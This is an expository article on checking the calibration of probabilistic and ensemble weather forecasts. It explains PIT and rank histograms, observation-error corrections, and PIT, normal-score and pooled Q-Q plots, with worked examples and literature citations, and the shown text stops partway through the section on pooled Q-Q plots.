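# Checking the calibration of multivariate ensemble forecasts with probability integral transform histograms and Q-Q plots

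## What does it mean for an ensemble forecast to be calibrated?

Weather services, central banks and financial risk managers use probabilistic forecasts, which assign probabilities to all the values a future quantity might take instead of predicting a single value. A forecasting method is calibrated if, over many cases, the outcomes behave like random draws from the distributions it issued. Probability integral transform (PIT) histograms and quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plots are graphical checks of calibration. Both apply most naturally to one quantity at a time, so checking forecasts of many quantities at once requires additional methods.

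### Distributions, quantiles and ensembles

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution a forecaster issues for a future quantity. For example, a forecaster might describe tomorrow's noon temperature in a town, Aldham, with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 10 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The cumulative distribution function, F, gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value y, so here F(10) = 0.5 and F(12) = 0.84. A quantile is the value that corresponds to a given cumulative probability. The 0.9 quantile of the Aldham forecast is 12.6 °C, so the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the temperature will be no higher than that. The letter F commonly stands for both the distribution and its cumulative distribution function.

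Weather models produce scenarios instead of a formula of this kind. A forecasting centre runs its model many times, from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere, and each run produces one scenario. The M scenarios form an ensemble, and each one is called a member. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) turns an ensemble into a predictive distribution in the standard way, by giving every member probability 1/M. If the five members of an ensemble forecast 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 °C for Aldham, the forecast probability of 10 °C or less is three fifths.

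*On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction* (Talagrand, Candille and Descamps, 2007) describes an ensemble as a substitute for a distribution that nobody can compute, because the state of a weather model has a million dimensions or more. The ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had 50 members at the time. That seems far too few for a million dimensions, but it is a reasonable sample for the temperature in one town.

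### Two towns at once

A second town, Birling, is a little colder than Aldham. A joint forecast covers the temperatures in both towns, so each ensemble member is a pair of temperatures. The table shows two ensembles that have the same temperatures for each town but pair them differently.

| Aldham (°C) | Birling, first ensemble | Total | Birling, second ensemble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
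| 9 | 8 | 17 | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| 11 | 10 | 21 | 8 | 19 |
| 13 | 12 | 25 | 6 | 19 |

The distribution of one variable taken alone is its marginal distribution. Both ensembles have the same marginal distribution for Aldham and the same one for Birling. They differ in their dependence structure, which is how the variables move together. Correlation, one measure of dependence, has its highest possible value, +1, in the first ensemble, where Birling is always warm when Aldham is warm, and its lowest, −1, in the second.

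The two forecasts are interchangeable for a resident of either town, but not for a company that heats both. If demand depends on the total of the two temperatures, the first ensemble gives a 20% chance of a total below 15 °C and the second gives none. The forecasts also differ for the maximum, since the chance that at least one town reaches 12 °C is 20% under the first ensemble and 40% under the second. Dependence matters in the same way for successive days in one place. If each of three nights has a 20% chance of frost, the chance of frost on all three is 0.8% when the nights are independent and 20% when frost comes on every night or none.

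The joint cumulative distribution function H(a, b) is the probability that Aldham is at or below a and Birling is at or below b. It equals C(F₁(a), F₂(b)), where F₁ and F₂ are the marginal cumulative distribution functions and C, called a copula, describes the dependence between the two variables. A forecaster can get both marginal distributions right and still get the dependence wrong.

Joint forecasts are common well outside meteorology. In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023) give the examples of forecasting economic growth, inflation and interest rates together, and of forecasting the returns on large groups of assets. They point out that people usually make joint forecasts because of the dependencies between variables, so evaluating each variable separately misses the dependencies that motivated the forecast. Yet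 Allen and colleagues observe that weather centres regularly issue ensembles of whole maps but rarely assess their calibration beyond individual locations.

### Why one case cannot test a forecast

Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, a joint property of the two that shows only over many cases. Talagrand and colleagues argue that if a forecast gives rain a 40% chance, neither a wet day nor a dry one makes it a success or a failure. Nor does a dry day make an 80% forecast a failure, since that forecast left a 20% chance of no rain. A forecaster can compare a prediction of 10 °C with the measured temperature, but has no observed distribution to compare with a forecast distribution, because the outcome is a single number and doesn't reveal the right probability.

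A single outcome is informative about a forecast only in extreme cases. An outcome far outside the forecast's whole range is evidence against it, and one inside an unusually narrow range is evidence for it. One outcome can also show that a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% was wrong. Other forecasts have to be judged over many cases. For example, it should freeze on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of freezing.

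*Verification of Probability Forecasts* (Ebert, 2007) examines 346 day-ahead rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, from 2003. The forecasters gave rain a 70% chance on 34 days. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have rained on about 24 of those days, but it rained on only 16. They gave rain a 10% chance on 55 days, and it rained on one. At every forecast probability above zero, it rained less often than forecast. No single dry day after a 70% forecast could have revealed this bias.

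### Three definitions of calibration

Unlike rain, which either occurs or doesn't, temperature can take any value, so "agreement" between forecasts and outcomes can mean several things. Three of these meanings recur throughout the literature. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) sets up the usual framework, in which the forecast F and the outcome Y are both random and have a joint distribution over cases. F is random because it changes from day to day.

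*Auto-calibration* is the strictest of the three. Gather all the cases in which the forecaster issued the same F; the outcomes in that group must follow F. Formally,

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

For the Aldham forecast to be calibrated, the temperature must be at or below 12 °C on 84% of the days when the forecast was normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the observed frequency must match the forecast probability at every other threshold too. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", and Talagrand and colleagues define it by the same condition. Knüppel and colleagues describe what this means for users, who should take an auto-calibrated forecast as it is because shifting its centre or changing its spread would not improve it.

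The definition is clear but hard to check, because forecasts seldom repeat exactly the same full distribution. Checking even a single probability can take years. Talagrand and colleagues consider an event that happens four times a year, a 50-member ensemble and ten successive forecasts for each date. They roughly estimate that it would take at least five years to see the event happen four times after a forecast of 1/50, and by then the forecasting centre will have changed its model.

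*Probabilistic calibration* pools all cases instead of grouping them. The PIT value of each case is F(Y), the predictive cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome. An outcome of 12 °C in Aldham has a PIT value of 0.84. The forecasts are probabilistically calibrated if the pooled PIT values are uniform on [0, 1], with a tenth of them below 0.1, half below 0.5 and so on. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2021) stress the practical consequence that prediction intervals then have their nominal coverage. For example, the range between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles contains the outcome in 90% of cases.

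*Marginal calibration* requires the average predictive distribution to equal the long-run distribution of outcomes, so that E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y. If the forecasts over several winters gave noon temperatures at or below zero an average probability of 15%, then 15% of noons should have been that cold. "Marginal" here refers to averaging over cases, not to taking one variable out of a joint forecast.

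Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Under auto-calibration, the outcomes in cases that share a continuous forecast F are draws from F, so their PIT values are uniform. The PIT values remain uniform when these groups are pooled, which is probabilistic calibration. Averaging both sides of the auto-calibration formula over all the forecasts gives P(Y ≤ y) = E[F(y)], which is marginal calibration.

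The reverse implications do not hold. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example. Each day has a signal μ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. Both can be read as departures from the seasonal norm. A forecaster who reads the signal with the wrong sign issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. Averaged over many days, these forecasts match the distribution of the outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so they are marginally calibrated. But on a day with μ = 2, the forecast is centred on −2 while the outcome is likely to be near +2. Over many days the PIT values pile up near 0 and 1, so the forecasts are not probabilistically calibrated. A forecast can also be probabilistically calibrated without being marginally calibrated, and Gneiting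 and Resin construct one that is both but still not auto-calibrated.

### What changes with several variables, and with a finite ensemble

Auto-calibration means the same thing for joint forecasts. Among the cases with the same joint forecast, the observed pairs of temperatures must follow that forecast. Probabilistic calibration does not extend as directly. Knüppel and colleagues explain that evaluating the joint distribution function H at the observed pair does not generally give a uniform result, even when the forecast is perfect. If the two towns' temperatures are independent, H at the observed pair is the product of two independent uniform numbers. This product averages one quarter, whereas a uniform number averages one half, and it falls below one half in about 85% of cases. If the temperatures always rise and fall together, H at the observed pair is uniform. The correct shape therefore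 depends on the dependence structure, so there is no single reference shape to test against.

Finite ensembles have a separate problem, even with a single variable. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that an ensemble whose members are independent draws from the true distribution is marginally calibrated but not auto-calibrated. For example, the five Aldham members, taken literally, give 8 °C no chance and 9 °C a chance of exactly one in five, but these are not the true probabilities. The forecast distributions match the true one only when averaged over many ensembles. Resin and colleagues note that the same applies to other forecasts made by sampling, including those from generative neural networks.

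Even the best possible raw ensemble would therefore fail a requirement of auto-calibration. A workable requirement is that the outcome should look like one more member. Allen and colleagues express this as exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the M members and the outcome is the same in any order. Someone given the M + 1 scenarios without labels could then do no better than guess which one happened. This definition applies to vectors as well as single numbers, but it is still an idealisation. For simplicity, Talagrand and colleagues ignore the dependence between members of the ECMWF ensemble they discuss, which started from pairs of opposite perturbations.

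### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In the example with the signal μ, a forecaster who ignores the signal and issues the climate distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2, is auto-calibrated. So is the expert who uses the signal and issues a distribution with variance 1. The expert's forecasts are sharper, meaning that the predictive distributions are more concentrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

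A scoring rule S(F, y) is a penalty for issuing the forecast F when y happens. It is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster issues the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected score. Proper scores respond to calibration and sharpness together, so they are suited to ranking forecasters, but Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, caution that they can hide what is wrong with an individual forecaster, such as the direction of a bias. Probability integral transform histograms and Q-Q plots are used to diagnose such faults.

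### Where the checks come from

Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, showed how to turn any continuous joint distribution into independent uniform variables, and suggested using the result to test whether a sample fits a hypothesised distribution. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, later introduced PIT values to forecast assessment. He also held that one should judge a forecaster only on the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, regardless of how the forecasts were made.

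Meteorologists developed a version for ensembles, the rank histogram, in the 1990s. Anderson (1996), in *A method of producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations*, used the members to divide the number line into equally probable bins. He reported that the British, European and American weather centres were already using the method, under the name Talagrand diagrams. *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems*, by Talagrand, Vautard and Strauss, and a paper by Hamill and Colucci followed in 1997. Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable ensembles can also produce flat histograms.

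Economists took up the idea through Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. They used decision theory to argue for checking directly whether a forecast distribution is correct. Users with different loss functions will disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better, but none of them can do better on average than with the correct distribution. They preferred histograms to significance tests alone, because a rejection doesn't show how to fix the forecast. The two fields later used quite different methods to check forecasts of many variables.

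## How does a probability integral transform histogram test calibration?

A temperature of 12 °C might be ordinary under Monday's forecast and extreme under Tuesday's, so we can't check a year of changing forecasts from the temperatures alone. PIT values put the outcomes on a common scale, from 0 at the bottom of the forecast distribution to 1 at the top. When the forecast is right, the PIT value F(Y) is uniform on that scale, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat, apart from chance variation.

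### Why PIT values should be uniform

Suppose that Y is a draw from a continuous distribution F. Pick any p between 0 and 1, and let q be the largest value at which F(q) = p. Because F never decreases, F(Y) is at or below p exactly when Y is at or below q. Therefore

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p.

A number is uniform on [0, 1] if it is at most p with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1. In the Aldham forecast, for example, the PIT value is at most 0.9 exactly when the temperature is at most 12.6 °C, which has a 90% chance if the forecast is right.

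Gneiting and Ranjan credit this theorem to Rosenblatt's 1952 paper. It holds for any continuous F, whether its density is bell-shaped, skewed or double-peaked, so PIT values from very different forecasts can go into one histogram. Gneiting and colleagues call uniformity a necessary condition for an ideal forecaster. If the histogram is further from flat than chance can explain, some of the forecasts were wrong, but a flat histogram doesn't prove that they were all right.

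### Rainfall and other distributions with jumps

The theorem fails when F has jumps. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of a dry day and spreads the other 40% over positive amounts of rain. F then jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero rainfall. Every dry day has a PIT value of exactly 0.6 and no day has a lower one, even if the forecast is perfect.

The randomised PIT value fills the gap:

Z = F(Y−) + V · [F(Y) − F(Y−)].

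Here F(Y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome strictly below Y, and V is a random number, uniform on [0, 1] and independent of the forecast and the outcome. On a dry day, Z is a random number between 0 and 0.6. On a wet day, there is no jump at Y, so Z is F(Y), which lies between 0.6 and 1. If the forecast is right, 60% of the Z values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and the other 40% between 0.6 and 1, so Z is uniform. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) uses this method for precipitation.

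Gneiting and Ranjan attribute this version of the PIT to Brockwell (2007) and extend it to forecasts that change from case to case. In *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform*, Oertel (2013) examines the underlying result, which Rüschendorf proved for any distribution function, with or without jumps. The randomisation loses no information about the outcome, because applying the quantile function of F to Z gives back Y.

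However, it can make the histogram uninformative about the amount of rain. Suppose a forecaster in a desert correctly gives every day a 95% chance of being dry. The dry days fill the scale evenly up to 0.95, and the wet days all fall above that value. In a histogram with ten bins, the top bin holds 10% of cases no matter how badly the forecaster predicts the amounts.

### Ranking the outcome among the members

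The distribution function of an ensemble of M members rises by 1/M at each member and is flat in between. At an outcome that differs from every member, it must therefore equal one of the M + 1 values 0, 1/M, 2/M, ..., 1. Each value corresponds to a rank of the outcome, which is one more than the number of members below it. The rank ranges from 1, when the outcome is below every member, to M + 1, when it is above them all. A rank histogram has one bar for each rank.

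If the outcome behaves like one more member, all the ranks are equally likely. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, prove this by counting. Exchangeability gives all (M + 1)! orderings of the members and the outcome the same probability. The outcome has a particular rank, say third, in M! of them, because the members can fill the other places in any order. The probability of each rank is therefore

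M! / (M + 1)! = 1/(M + 1).

With two members there are six orderings. The outcome comes lowest in two of them, in the middle in two and highest in two.

The proof doesn't require the members to be independent. This matters because even if a forecasting centre draws its members independently each day, they all tend to be high on warm days and low on cold ones, so they are correlated over a season. Bröcker and Kantz show that pooling the days makes the members dependent but keeps them exchangeable. They don't consider ensembles that combine markedly different models, because the members of those ensembles are distinguishable.

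The counting argument assumes that no two values are equal, but in rainfall forecasts the outcome and many of the members are often exactly zero. Breaking these ties at random keeps every ordering equally likely. For example, if the day is dry and 12 of 20 members are too, the outcome receives a random rank from 1 to 13. *IRENE* (2026), which evaluates a neural-network ensemble for short-range rainfall forecasts over Italy, uses a separate random draw for every grid point and case.

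Even when an ensemble is calibrated, the outcome falls outside its range with probability 2/(M + 1), the chance that the outcome's rank is 1 or M + 1. This probability is 33% for the five-member Aldham ensemble, 9.5% for 20 members and 3.9% for 50. The range of a 20-member ensemble is therefore a prediction interval of about 90%, and a user who treats it as the full range of possibilities will be wrong about one day in ten. Outcomes outside the range count against the ensemble only if they occur more often than 2/(M + 1). If they occur much less often, the ensemble is too wide.

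### From forecast archive to histogram

The procedure is nearly the same for both kinds of forecast.

1. Choose a variable, a place and a lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. An example is the noon temperature in Aldham two days ahead.
2. Pair each forecast in the archive with the observation for the same time, and drop cases where either is missing.
3. For a predictive distribution, calculate F(Y), randomising at any jump. For an ensemble, count the members below the observation, add one, and break ties at random. If the observations have sizeable errors, first adjust the forecasts as described below.
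4. Divide the interval [0, 1] into bins of equal width, or give each of the M + 1 ranks its own bar.
5. Divide the number of cases in each bar by the total, and draw a horizontal line at the height expected under calibration. This is 1/10 for ten bins and 1/(M + 1) for ranks.
6. Compare the bars with the line, allowing for chance variation, which depends on the number of cases and bins.

With 1,000 forecasts from a 20-member ensemble, each of the 21 bars should hold about 48 cases, and about 95 observations should fall outside the ensemble's range.

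Many evaluations pool places as well as dates. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learned weather ensemble, ranks the true value in every grid cell at every evaluation time. *IRENE* also pools grid points, but has a histogram for each lead time as well as an overall one, to show how calibration changes as forecasts extend further ahead.

### What the standard shapes mean

The error in the forecasts determines the shape of the histogram. Suppose the outcomes follow a distribution G while the forecaster issues F. A PIT value is at or below p when the outcome is at or below the p quantile of F, so the share of such values is G(F⁻¹(p)). When the distributions change from day to day, Gneiting and colleagues average this share over all cases. Under probabilistic calibration, the average equals p.

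Let the outcomes be standard normal, N(0, 1), and the forecasts N(0, s²), so that the centre is right but the spread is wrong by a factor s. The p quantile of the forecast is sΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The share of PIT values below p is therefore

Φ(sΦ⁻¹(p)).

For p = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.28. If the forecast spread is half what it should be, s = 0.5 and the share of values below 0.1 is Φ(−0.64), or 26%. By symmetry, another 26% lie above 0.9. If the spread is twice what it should be, s = 2 and the share below 0.1 is Φ(−2.56), or about 0.5%.

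For an error in the mean, let the forecasts be N(m, 1). Their p quantile is m + Φ⁻¹(p), so the share below p is

Φ(m + Φ⁻¹(p)).

The table gives the percentage of cases in each tenth of the scale. The last column is for forecasts that are too high by half a standard deviation (m = 0.5).

| PIT value | Spread halved (s = 0.5) | Spread doubled (s = 2) | Mean too high (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 26.1 | 0.5 | 21.7 |
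| 0.1–0.2 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 26.1 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

Underdispersed forecasts produce a U-shaped histogram, because the forecast distributions are too narrow and too many outcomes land in their tails. Overdispersed forecasts produce a dome-shaped one. If forecasts are too high, the histogram slopes down from left to right, because outcomes tend to fall in the lower part of the forecast distribution. If forecasts are too low, it slopes up.

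Differentiating the two formulas gives the histogram's exact height relative to a flat histogram. With the wrong spread, this relative height is s·exp[(1 − s²)z²/2], where z = Φ⁻¹(p). It equals s in the middle, where z = 0, and towards the ends it grows without limit when s is below 1 and falls to zero when s is above 1. With a shifted mean, the relative height is exp(−mz − m²/2), which falls steadily from left to right when m is positive.

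Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, relate a U-shaped histogram to prediction intervals that are too narrow and a dome-shaped one to intervals that are too wide. The table shows how large the effect is. A forecaster's 80% interval runs from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile, so it should miss 20% of outcomes. It misses 52% when the spread is halved and only 1% when the spread is doubled.

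Rank histograms take the same shapes as PIT histograms. If a 20-member ensemble has half the right spread, about 37% of outcomes fall outside its range, compared with 9.5% for a calibrated ensemble.

Smaller calibration errors change the histogram less. One of the simulated examples in Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen has a forecast standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1, which puts about 17% of cases in each outer tenth. Another uses a skewed forecast whose left tail is too light and whose right tail is too heavy. For this forecast, the formula G(F⁻¹(p)) gives 25% of cases in the lowest tenth of the histogram, almost none in the highest, and a second, lower peak of 13% just above the middle. This histogram fits none of the three standard descriptions, but it still shows where the forecast distribution has too much or too little probability.

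Errors in the mean and spread can also occur together. If the forecasts are too high by 0.5 and have half the right spread, the lowest tenth holds 44% of cases and the highest 13%. The histogram is a lopsided U because the bias partly hides the lack of spread at the upper end. *GenCast* therefore treats the rank histogram as a guide to spread only when the bias is fairly small.

Gneiting and Ranjan define dispersion by the variance of the PIT values, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) for a uniform variable. Forecasts are underdispersed if the variance is larger and overdispersed if it is smaller. In the table, halving the spread gives a variance of 0.148 and doubling it gives 0.032. This definition is a convenient label for the histogram's shape, but it doesn't identify the cause. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, warn that forecasting centres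 can make their forecasts worse by tuning the spread in response to such diagnostics, because other faults can produce the same shapes.

### Errors in the observations

One such cause is measurement error, which is separate from the forecast. The calculations so far assume that the outcome is known exactly, but forecasters usually have only a measurement of it. Even if the true value is exchangeable with the members, the measurement is not, because its error makes it more variable than the members.

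Suppose that the truth has standard deviation σ around the centre of the forecast, and that the measurement adds an independent error with standard deviation r. The measurement then has standard deviation √(σ² + r²). A perfect forecast, with spread σ, looks like one whose spread is wrong by the factor

s = σ / √(σ² + r²).

For the Aldham forecast, σ is 2 °C. If the thermometer error is 0.5 °C, s is 0.97 and each outer tenth holds 10.7% of cases, which is hard to tell from 10%. But for a forecast a few hours ahead, with σ also 0.5 °C, s is 0.71 and each outer tenth holds 18%. Thermometer error therefore distorts the histogram most at short lead times, where good forecasts are sharpest.

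Hamill warned of this effect in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) demonstrated it in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, using the Lorenz model, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Because they generated the truth themselves, they could give the ensemble exactly the right spread. Each experiment had 60,000 forecasts of 51 members each. The histogram was almost flat when they ranked the true values, but strongly U-shaped when they added random errors to the observations. They got a very similar histogram from error-free observations and an ensemble with a quarter of the right initial spread, so the histogram alone could not distinguish the two causes.

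The remedy is to add a separate random draw from the observation error distribution to each member, then rank the observation among these noisy members. This restores exchangeability, since every value is now a possible truth plus an error. In the Lorenz experiment, it made the histogram flat again. For a normal predictive distribution, the equivalent is to increase the standard deviation from σ to √(σ² + r²) before calculating the PIT value.

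Saetra and colleagues then applied the remedy to ECMWF forecasts of ocean waves, using measurements from buoys and platforms. If a 51-member ensemble is calibrated, 3.8% of observations should fall outside its range. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of wave heights fell outside the range of the raw ensemble. After they added noise equal to 12% of the wave height, their estimate of the measurement error, fewer than 10% did. The ensemble was still underdispersed, but much less than it had seemed. They suggest that observation errors also explain part of the underdispersion in earlier studies of ECMWF forecasts. In one of those studies, 22% of temperatures fell outside the range of a 32-member ensemble, compared with an expected 6%.

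Adding observation noise to the members before ranking them has since become common practice. *Massively Parallel Implicit Equal-Weights Particle Filter for Ocean Drift Trajectory Forecasting* (2019) does this in 1,222 simulated experiments, and the R function documented in *Rank histogram for an ensemble* has an option for it.

The correction depends on a good estimate of the error, however, because adding too much noise can hide a real lack of spread. When Saetra and colleagues added noise to an underdispersed ensemble even though the observations were perfect, the outer bars shrank and a false hump appeared in the middle. A reliability diagram, which compares the forecast probability of an event with how often the event occurs, can help here. In the Lorenz experiments, observation errors barely changed this diagram, but a real lack of spread distorted it noticeably.

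Weather centres often verify forecasts against an analysis, their own best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. This can cause a problem that adding noise does not solve. Saetra and colleagues point out that ECMWF placed the starting states of its members symmetrically around the analysis, so at the start of the forecast the analysis always lay inside the ensemble, with or without added noise. Their results suggest that this artefact affects rank histograms for up to about a day, and that it matters less when forecasters verify against direct observations instead.

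## What does a Q-Q plot show?

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot compares two distributions by plotting the quantiles of one against the matching quantiles of the other, such as median against median. The points lie on the diagonal if the distributions are identical, and on another straight line if one is a shifted or stretched copy of the other.

Forecasters use the name "Q-Q plot" for two plots that test different properties. A PIT Q-Q plot compares the PIT values with a uniform distribution and tests probabilistic calibration. A pooled Q-Q plot pools all the forecasts, compares their quantiles with those of the observations, and tests only marginal calibration. The axes usually show which plot it is. A PIT Q-Q plot uses a probability scale, or a normal scale if the PIT values have been transformed. A pooled Q-Q plot uses the units of the observations, so a temperature plot with degrees on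 both axes is a pooled Q-Q plot. The same distinction appears in *graphical evaluation methodology*, the documentation of the R package topmodels.

### Sorted PIT values and normal scores

A PIT Q-Q plot of n cases shows the i-th smallest PIT value against (i − 0.5)/n, which is roughly where the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers should fall. For example, five days in Aldham with PIT values of 0.84, 0.31, 0.07, 0.62 and 0.50 give the points (0.1, 0.07), (0.3, 0.31), (0.5, 0.50), (0.7, 0.62) and (0.9, 0.84). Rainfall needs randomised PIT values here too.

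A Q-Q plot shows the information in the PIT histogram in cumulative form. If the forecasts are too high by half a standard deviation, half of the PIT values lie below 0.31, and the curve falls below the diagonal. If the forecast spread is half what it should be, a quarter of the PIT values lie below 0.09 and a quarter above 0.91, so the curve is steep in the middle. If the spread is twice what it should be, half of the PIT values lie between 0.37 and 0.63, so the curve is shallow in the middle.

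Unlike a histogram, a PIT Q-Q plot does not require choosing a number of bins. Gneiting and colleagues consider cumulative plots adequate for small samples and marked departures from uniformity, but find that histograms show small departures better when the sample is large.

A normal-score plot is the same plot on a different scale. The normal score of a case is Φ⁻¹(F(Y)), the PIT value passed through the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the horizontal positions become Φ⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n). If the forecast is itself normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, the score is simply

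(Y − m)/s,

the forecast error in units of the forecast's own standard deviation. An outcome of 12 °C in Aldham, where the forecast had mean 10 and standard deviation 2, has a normal score of 1. The forecasts don't have to be normal, however, since the scores of any correct continuous forecast follow a standard normal distribution.

Suppose the outcomes are N(0, 1) and the forecasts are N(0, s²). The scores Y/s have standard deviation 1/s, so the plot is a straight line through the origin with slope 1/s. Halving the forecast spread gives a slope of 2, and doubling it gives a slope of 0.5. If the forecasts are N(m, s²), the line has the same slope but its intercept is −m/s. For forecasts that are too high by 0.5 and have half the right spread, the line has slope 2 and intercept −1. In the histogram, the bias partly hid the lack of spread, but the normal-score plot shows the bias as a shift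 and the spread error as a change in slope.

A bend in the line means the forecast distributions have the wrong shape. If the left end turns down and the right end turns up, the outcomes reach further into both tails than forecast, so the forecast tails are too light. If the ends flatten, the forecast tails are too heavy. If both ends curve upwards, the outcomes are more skewed towards high values than the forecasts.

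### Seeing into the tails

The normal scale is most useful for rare outcomes. On the uniform scale, everything below the forecast's 0.001 quantile occupies a thousandth of the axis. Suppose that five of 1,000 outcomes fall there, where a calibrated forecast would average one. Chance alone would put five or more there about 0.4% of the time. In a ten-bin histogram, the four extra cases raise the lowest bar from about 100 to about 104, well within chance variation. In the normal-score plot, the five lowest points all lie below −3.09, although the fifth lowest of 1,000 scores should be near −2.6.

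Gneiting and colleagues judged that transforming to the normal scale helps with formal tests of independence but seems to make little difference otherwise. That is reasonable for errors in the centre or spread, which are easy to see on either scale, but the normal scale is more useful than they suggest for anyone concerned with extremes such as floods or financial losses. The extreme points also vary the most by chance on the normal scale, so they need the widest confidence bands.

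A small ensemble removes most of this advantage. With 20 members, the rank shows only which of 21 intervals the outcome fell into, so an outcome 0.1 °C below the coldest member counts the same as one 10 °C below it. The plot has just 20 points, one for each boundary between neighbouring ranks. The kth point has height Φ⁻¹(k/21), and its horizontal position is Φ⁻¹ of the share of outcomes with rank k or lower. The lowest plotted score is therefore Φ⁻¹(1/21), or about −1.67. With 50 members it is −2.06, and reaching −3.09 takes about 1,000 members.

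The plot still shows errors of spread. If a 20-member ensemble has half the right spread, about 18.5% of outcomes fall below every member, which puts the lowest point at a horizontal position of −0.90. The line from the centre to that point has a slope of about 1.9, close to the slope of 2 expected from a full distribution.

An analyst can extend the plot by placing the outcomes of each rank at random within that rank's interval, but the extra detail then comes from the random numbers. Fitting a smooth distribution to the ensemble members also extends the plot, but the tails then depend on the type of distribution the analyst chose.

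### Predictive Q-Q plots in hydrology

River forecasters in particular have used the PIT Q-Q plot. Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, argued that hydrologists had borrowed methods that meteorologists designed for yes-or-no events and had overlooked the PIT methods of economists. They agreed with Diebold and colleagues that a graph reveals more than a test alone, but preferred a cumulative plot to a histogram because it avoids a subjective choice of bins. They put the PIT values on the horizontal axis and the cumulative share of cases on the vertical axis. On these axes, forecasts that are too narrow give a curve steep at both ends and shallow in the middle.

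They tried the plot on hourly forecasts for the Tanaro, a river in north-west Italy, during a major flood in November 2002. One forecast was an ensemble from 100 different sets of model parameters. The other added to this ensemble the errors that remained after fitting the model. The plot showed that the first forecast was far too narrow. The second stayed within the 5% confidence bands, with a slight tendency to be too low six hours ahead.

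The fuller forecast also did better on the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule in the units of the forecast, but the margin was modest. It scored 7.7 against 8.8 cubic metres per second one hour ahead, and 23.6 against 25.8 six hours ahead. A forecaster could not have learned from these scores alone that the ensemble's main fault was being too narrow. However, Laio and Tamea warn that a forecast can pass the PIT checks and still have no operational value. They recommend a second graph, showing the costs to a user who pays for flood precautions up to some river level and suffers losses if the water goes higher.

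In *Critical evaluation of parameter consistency and predictive uncertainty in hydrological modeling*, Thyer, Renard and colleagues (2009) swapped the axes back and called the result a predictive QQ plot. They used it to compare four ways of fitting a rainfall-runoff model to the Horton catchment in New South Wales, Australia, where daily runoff is below 2 mm on 97.5% of days. Two were versions of least squares, and the other two also estimated the errors in the rainfall measurements.

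They plotted low and high flows separately. In a single plot of all days, the low flows would have hidden the pattern in the high ones. Below 2 mm, all four methods overestimated the uncertainty. Ordinary least squares did so because it assumes errors of the same size at every flow, and the other three did so because they assumed a measurement error of 0.4 mm even when the river was almost dry. Above 2 mm, both least-squares methods predicted too little runoff, and many observations fell outside the predicted range. The methods that allowed for rainfall errors came closer to the diagonal but still predicted too little.

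Thyer and colleagues could not explain the remaining underprediction. If they sorted the days by observed runoff, the sorting may have caused some of it, because even perfect forecasts look too low on days selected for high outcomes. In the earlier example with a daily signal μ, the expert who issues N(μ, 1) is exactly right, but the expert's normal score averages 1 on days when the outcome is 2. Splitting the cases by something known in advance, such as the forecast mean, avoids this problem.

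### Pooling the forecasts

A pooled Q-Q plot starts from the average of the n predictive distributions,

F̄(y) = [F₁(y) + F₂(y) + ... + Fₙ(y)]/n,

where F₁ is now the forecast for the first case, F₂ for the second, and so on. For an ensemble, this amounts to putting the members from every case into one large sample. The plot then sets each quantile of F̄ against the same quantile of the observations. Under marginal calibration, the points follow the diagonal.

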